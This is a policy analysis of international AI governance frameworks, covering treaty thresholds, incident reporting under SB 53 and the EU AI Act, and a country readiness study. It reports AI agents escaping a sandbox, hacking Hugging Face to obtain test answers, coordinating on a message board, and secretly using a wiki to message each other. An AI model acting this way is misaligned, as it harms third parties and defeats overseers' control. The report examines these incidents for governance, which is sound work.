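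Rough arithmetic shows why the limit is so small. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but the upper threshold of 10²⁴ would take about four years, by which time inspectors might have found them. A small hidden group of chips could therefore do some training that requires approval without seeking it, but could hardly do prohibited training.

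Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether these are running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring. Because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, the treaty would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a researcher can memorize a new training method.

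An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect these two to bring in nearly every other country by offering those that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes and sanctioning those that don't.

### The case against it

The most immediate objection is that the United States does not want such an institution. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. An institution without the United States could still define incidents, write test standards and examine models that anyone can download, but it could not verify what happens in American data centres, where much of the riskiest training takes place.

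Scher and colleagues also concede that their treaty has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful abilities that future models might have, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some new openings for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a one in ten chance of extinction is intolerable, and they say many experts put the chance at around that level. Their argument depends heavily on that estimate. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of escaping human control would have to give up a great deal to prevent very little, and would have more reason to prefer a lighter institution that deals with hacking and biological weapons.

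Thresholds are another weak point. Computation is easy to count in advance, but a fixed limit allows more and more capable models as algorithms improve. The Call's capability thresholds avoid this problem by measuring the capabilities people fear, but testers can usually apply them only after developers have trained the model, when someone could already steal or misuse it. An institution would probably need both, using computation to decide which models to test and capability tests to determine whether they are dangerous.

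Delangue's speech to the Security Council suggests another objection. He thinks the biggest danger is the "asymmetry" between the few companies and countries that have powerful AI and everyone else, and he wants more open-source tools to reduce it. A treaty that puts large clusters of chips under inspection and two governments in charge might increase that asymmetry. Poorer countries would especially have reason to ask what became of the Call's promise about access. Scher and colleagues do preserve access to today's AI, which would be valuable to countries that have little of it now, but those countries would have no vote on when the freeze ended.

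Critics on the other side think exploring an institution is too slow. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks, welcomed the leaders' concern in September but wanted each country to act at once. He proposed requiring companies to get a licence before they develop or release a system, holding executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halting AI that improves itself, and excluding companies that do not comply. The 20 countries that signed the Call could try most of this without waiting for the UN. Exclusion would work well for a market as large as the EU's. Iceland or Kenya would have less influence, since a developer might stop selling there, which would widen the gap in access.

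Starting with the tasks that do not depend on inspectors is probably more promising. A common definition of an incident, a duty officer in each capital, and a fixed list of tests would be useful to the signatories even if the United States and China never joined, and to a verifying institution if one were created later. Amodei's idea of a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons might attract both powers, since neither would have to slow down, though bans on specific uses are very hard to verify.

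### What had happened by December

Very little had happened in public by early December 2026, less than four weeks after the Paris Declaration was signed. BetaKit noted the day after the signing that the declaration was still open to new endorsements and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. There was no public sign yet of the shared repository, the standard format for findings, or a decision on the cooperation mechanism for incidents. It is too early to call this a failure, but the declaration contains no deadlines against which to judge progress.

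UN members had not publicly begun to explore the institution the Call proposes. The closest equivalent was the framework for managing AI risk that Guterres requested in Bridgetown. The framework overlaps with the Call's request for standards, but it does not include verification or a duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold.

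## How the frameworks compare on risk, capacity and follow-up

Governments have produced about a dozen frameworks since November 2023. In the table, "who checks" means anyone whose job is to find out whether members keep their promises.

| Framework | Legal force | Word for risk | Capacity promised | Who checks | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | "Substantial" | Support in principle for developing countries | Nobody | Both |
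| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Non-binding | "Severe" | Education, joint research, talent | Nobody | US only |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Non-binding | None for frontier AI | Data, computing power, talent, finance | Nobody | China only |
| New Delhi declaration | Non-binding | None | Shared tools, guidance on training | Nobody | Both |
| Network of safety institutes | Non-binding | No graded term | Testing skills among members | Members compare test results, not promises | US only |
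| Britain's agreements with the US, Canada and Norway | Non-binding | No graded term | Staff exchanges, shared methods | The partners themselves | US only |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Separate announcements | "Incident", undefined | None | Nobody | Both |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | "Severity and probability" of impacts on rights | Digital skills at home, encouragement for outsiders | National bodies and a conference of the parties | US signed but has not ratified |
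| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | Non-binding | No graded term | Computing power, data, models, skills | Nobody | Both |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Binding once in force | No graded term | Training, a matching platform | A Council, with no duty to check safety | China only |
| Call for Control | Non-binding | "Capability thresholds", undefined | Access to trusted evaluation | Nobody yet | Neither |
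| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Non-binding | Named dangers, no scale | Comparable test results | Nobody | Neither |

The United States and China both take part in only four of the twelve frameworks, and none of those four has anyone who checks whether members comply. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, neither country wants an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

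Kerry and colleagues are less worried by the lack of one strong agreement. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data takes another route if a cable fails, and argue that many overlapping frameworks are more resilient than a single central body. Some will duplicate each other and some will fail, but governments can learn from each attempt. This argument works only if the frameworks have different weaknesses, but most of those in the table have the same one.

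The UN texts and the later summits mostly promise to help poorer countries use AI rather than test it. Members of the safety network help one another improve their testing, but nearly all of them are rich. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration would give poorer countries more access to test results, but nobody has offered to pay for the work.

### "Significant", "substantial" and "severe"

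International lawyers had ranked words like these by severity long before the Bletchley summit. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on hazardous activities that might harm another country, such as running a chemical plant beside a border river. The articles are not a treaty, but they are a useful guide to what the words usually mean. In its commentary, the commission explains that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial".

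The commission's definition of risk combines the likelihood of harm with its size, so it covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. It would include a factory with an even chance of ruining a neighbouring country's fishing for a season. It would also include a factory with one chance in ten thousand of exploding and killing 50,000 people in that country, which averages out at five deaths.

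The governments at Bletchley used "significant" for the risks of everyday AI and "substantial" for those of frontier AI, and the commission ranks the two words in the same order. This could be a coincidence, because the commission was grading harm, whereas the governments were describing risk and did not refer to the commission's scale. That scale does not include "severe", the word used at Seoul.

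Under the commission's articles, a state must take precautions when there is a risk of significant harm. The Bletchley governments chose a stronger word than "significant" but attached no firm duty to it.

California has a definition with numbers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

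- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Even this definition gives numbers only for the size of the harm, not its probability, so lawyers could still argue over whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is "material".

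### What a threshold gains and loses in diplomacy

A threshold defines what counts as a severe risk, so governments are left to argue about whether a model meets it. If the ministers in Seoul had adopted California's figures, no government could later have denied that a model likely to cause 200 deaths was a severe risk. A government could still have disputed the estimated number of deaths, but it would have needed evidence.

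A threshold also lets people decide in advance what to do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not have to debate whether the risk was serious, because the threshold had already defined that. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response, so this is weak evidence that rival governments could do the same.

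Precise texts attract fewer signatures. The United States and China could both endorse "substantial risks" because neither gave anything up. With a numerical threshold, each would have had to ask how close its own companies were to it and who would measure that. Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since a disaster that injures 50 people is about as serious as one that injures 51, and governments might come to treat everything below it as acceptable.

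Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, sort AI risks by urgency and potential consequences, and deliberately set no numerical thresholds for either. They recommend rapid response where harm is urgent but local, long-term monitoring where it is widespread but gradual, and tests before release where it is both urgent and hard to reverse. Without thresholds, two governments could agree to all of this and still put the same model in different groups.

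A better solution is to use different thresholds for different duties. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that American state laws should require brief reports on a wide range of incidents and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. The same approach would probably help diplomats, because a government risks far less by agreeing to telephone another about a minor escape than by agreeing to stop a training run.

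### The July break-in under each text

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack computers. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

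About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Their instructions were to hack within the test, not to leave it. The case is a good test of the frameworks because it was plainly a warning, but the known damage was small and no one was hurt.

**The summit texts.** The break-in fits the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control" and, more closely, the Seoul ministers' example of a model that evades human oversight. Neither text requires anyone to tell another government, and each country decides for itself what to do next. The 2025 Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration contain nothing specific on this kind of event.

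In Seoul, leaders listed incident monitoring among the steps their countries might take together. But no member of the network of safety institutes has to report an incident to the others, and the network cannot demand a developer's records. The US–UK memorandum allowed the two countries' institutes to discuss what they knew, as far as the law and their contracts with companies permitted.

**The United States and China** had not yet set up their incident channel in July, and they still have not defined what counts as an incident. If each country had to report escapes by its own models, Washington would have had to warn Beijing. Washington probably would not have had to give a warning if the channel covered only national security threats, as the United States had proposed before the September summit, because the agents were trying to get test answers from a private company.

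The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to imposing a legal duty to share information, but it is not in force and the United States has not ratified it. If it entered into force and the United States ratified it, the United States would have to share relevant information with the other parties "as appropriate", with no deadline. The UN texts of 2024 impose no duty to report incidents, and neither do the main provisions of the Shanghai organisation's agreement.

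The 2001 articles require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, but they would not fill the gap because they cover only harm with physical consequences. They would apply if agents opened a dam's floodgates in another country, but not if agents copied the dam operator's files.

**The autumn texts.** The Call for Control asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the American government did not sign it. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Declaration. If the same agents escaped again today, OpenAI would be committed to sharing information and having a way of stopping them, but it could still choose whom to tell and when.

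### Why the laws with numbers and deadlines did not settle it

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against the law's four categories of incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so they did not apply. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

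1. The model must use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass their restrictions, but they may simply have tried every available way to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was not public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The break-in arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not honesty.
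3. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This was the hardest to meet, since there were no injuries and little financial loss.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in. An official from the emergency office was firmer, telling a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The law is more precise than the international texts, but officials still received no report on one of the most important AI incidents of the year. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not require proof of danger before a report, because reports are supposed to help officials work out how dangerous an event was.

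Even a report to California might not have reached other countries. The law, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

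The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

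However, the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one it never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, its part in the attack might give the Commission an argument for applying the duty anyway.

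### How governments found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Governments then became involved in different ways:

- **United States.** By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told it before telling the public. The FBI declined to comment, as Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that day.
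- **European Union.** By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- **Britain.** On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether they are adequate. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), refers to the break-in as "widely reported". It also asks whether voluntary commitments from companies are still sufficient.

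There is no public evidence that any government learned of the break-in through one of the international frameworks. This is only partial evidence against the idea that overlapping frameworks make up for each other's failures, because several of them did not exist when it happened.

OpenAI did file an incident report with the European Commission, but about a different episode. In the spring, outside researchers discovered that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to message each other. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard. OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world on such behaviour, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

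As the wiki shows, a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and a government that relies on the company's report will not notice it either. Better definitions cannot fix this. Independent investigators or inspectors would help more than another reporting deadline.

Chatham House expects lasting AI governance to emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. Events after July partly fit this view. Within four months there were two new international texts and a promised incident channel, but no new binding duty, apparently because the break-in hurt nobody and so was not a big enough crisis.

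### Do states keep promises that do not bind them?

The best-known research on this question is by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which selects commitments from each G7 summit and scores every member's compliance. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The group converts the average score into a percentage, so that +1 becomes 100% and 0 becomes 50%. These averages have usually been around 75% or more.

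This is encouraging for declarations, but the scores are easy to misread. If the 27 governments that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement had each sent an official to a workshop on risk thresholds, a generous scorer might have given each government a 0, which would have put compliance at 50% even though no thresholds had been set.

High scores also don't show that the promise caused the action. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with treaties is often high because states mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway. The AI frameworks give some support to this view. Britain and the United States easily kept their promise of one joint test, which their new institutes already wanted to run. The Seoul threshold plan, which would have required governments to do something new and difficult, lapsed.

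A fair score for AI promises would therefore need to account for how demanding each promise was. The promises would also need to be specific enough to score. "Taking note of" a voluntary initiative in New Delhi, for example, is too vague.

### A study that grades 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues published their study in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The study measures how ready countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI, including through international cooperation and capacity-building. It does not test whether governments kept particular promises.

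The study covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) down to D. An S or an A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, while actions such as exercises must date from 2024 or later.

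The indicator for sharing information about risks across borders shows how the grading works:

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| D | None of the things below |
| C | Its computer emergency team belongs to an international network |
| B | A sharing agreement that covers AI, a joint warning with another country, or a joint exercise |
| A | A joint exercise with an AI scenario, plus an agreement or a joint warning |
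| S | All three |

By these rules Britain should get at least a B, because it issued a joint warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks with its Five Eyes partners in June. To get an A, it would also need to have practised with another country for an AI incident.

Countries did best on the preparations that are easiest to make on paper. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for taking part in international bodies. Only around a quarter (about six countries) had them for reporting incidents, and fewer than 30% (at most seven) had them for sharing warnings and running exercises across borders. The July break-in also exposed this gap in incident reporting and cross-border coordination.

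High-income countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries scored about the same as the poorest group, which is surprising if readiness depends mainly on money. But that group had only three countries, so a different choice of countries could easily have changed the result. The sample also leaves out Kenya, the only member of the safety network that is not rich, and Norway and Finland, which led the Call for Control.

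The capacity-building grade depends mostly on what a country does at home. A country can get a B by training its own officials and publishing a manual, without helping anyone abroad. For an A, it must also support a programme for other countries and offer a public tool, but the programme can be any size. One workshop for ten foreign officials would count as much as China's 5,000 training places, provided it covered governance, safety or ethics.

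The grade for international participation has a similar weakness. A country gets a B if it has taken part in AI governance through a body such as the UN and signed a joint statement, even if it has done nothing the statement promised.

The study relies on public documents, so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are. It also leaves out military AI. Qiao and colleagues chart each country's grades but do not combine them into overall scores or rankings, which probably helps to avoid a diplomatic quarrel. The writing group worked entirely at Chinese institutions, although one of the study's three leaders is at Cambridge and its contributors come from many countries. The writing group's affiliations are no reason to dismiss the results, especially as the criteria are public and another team could apply them.
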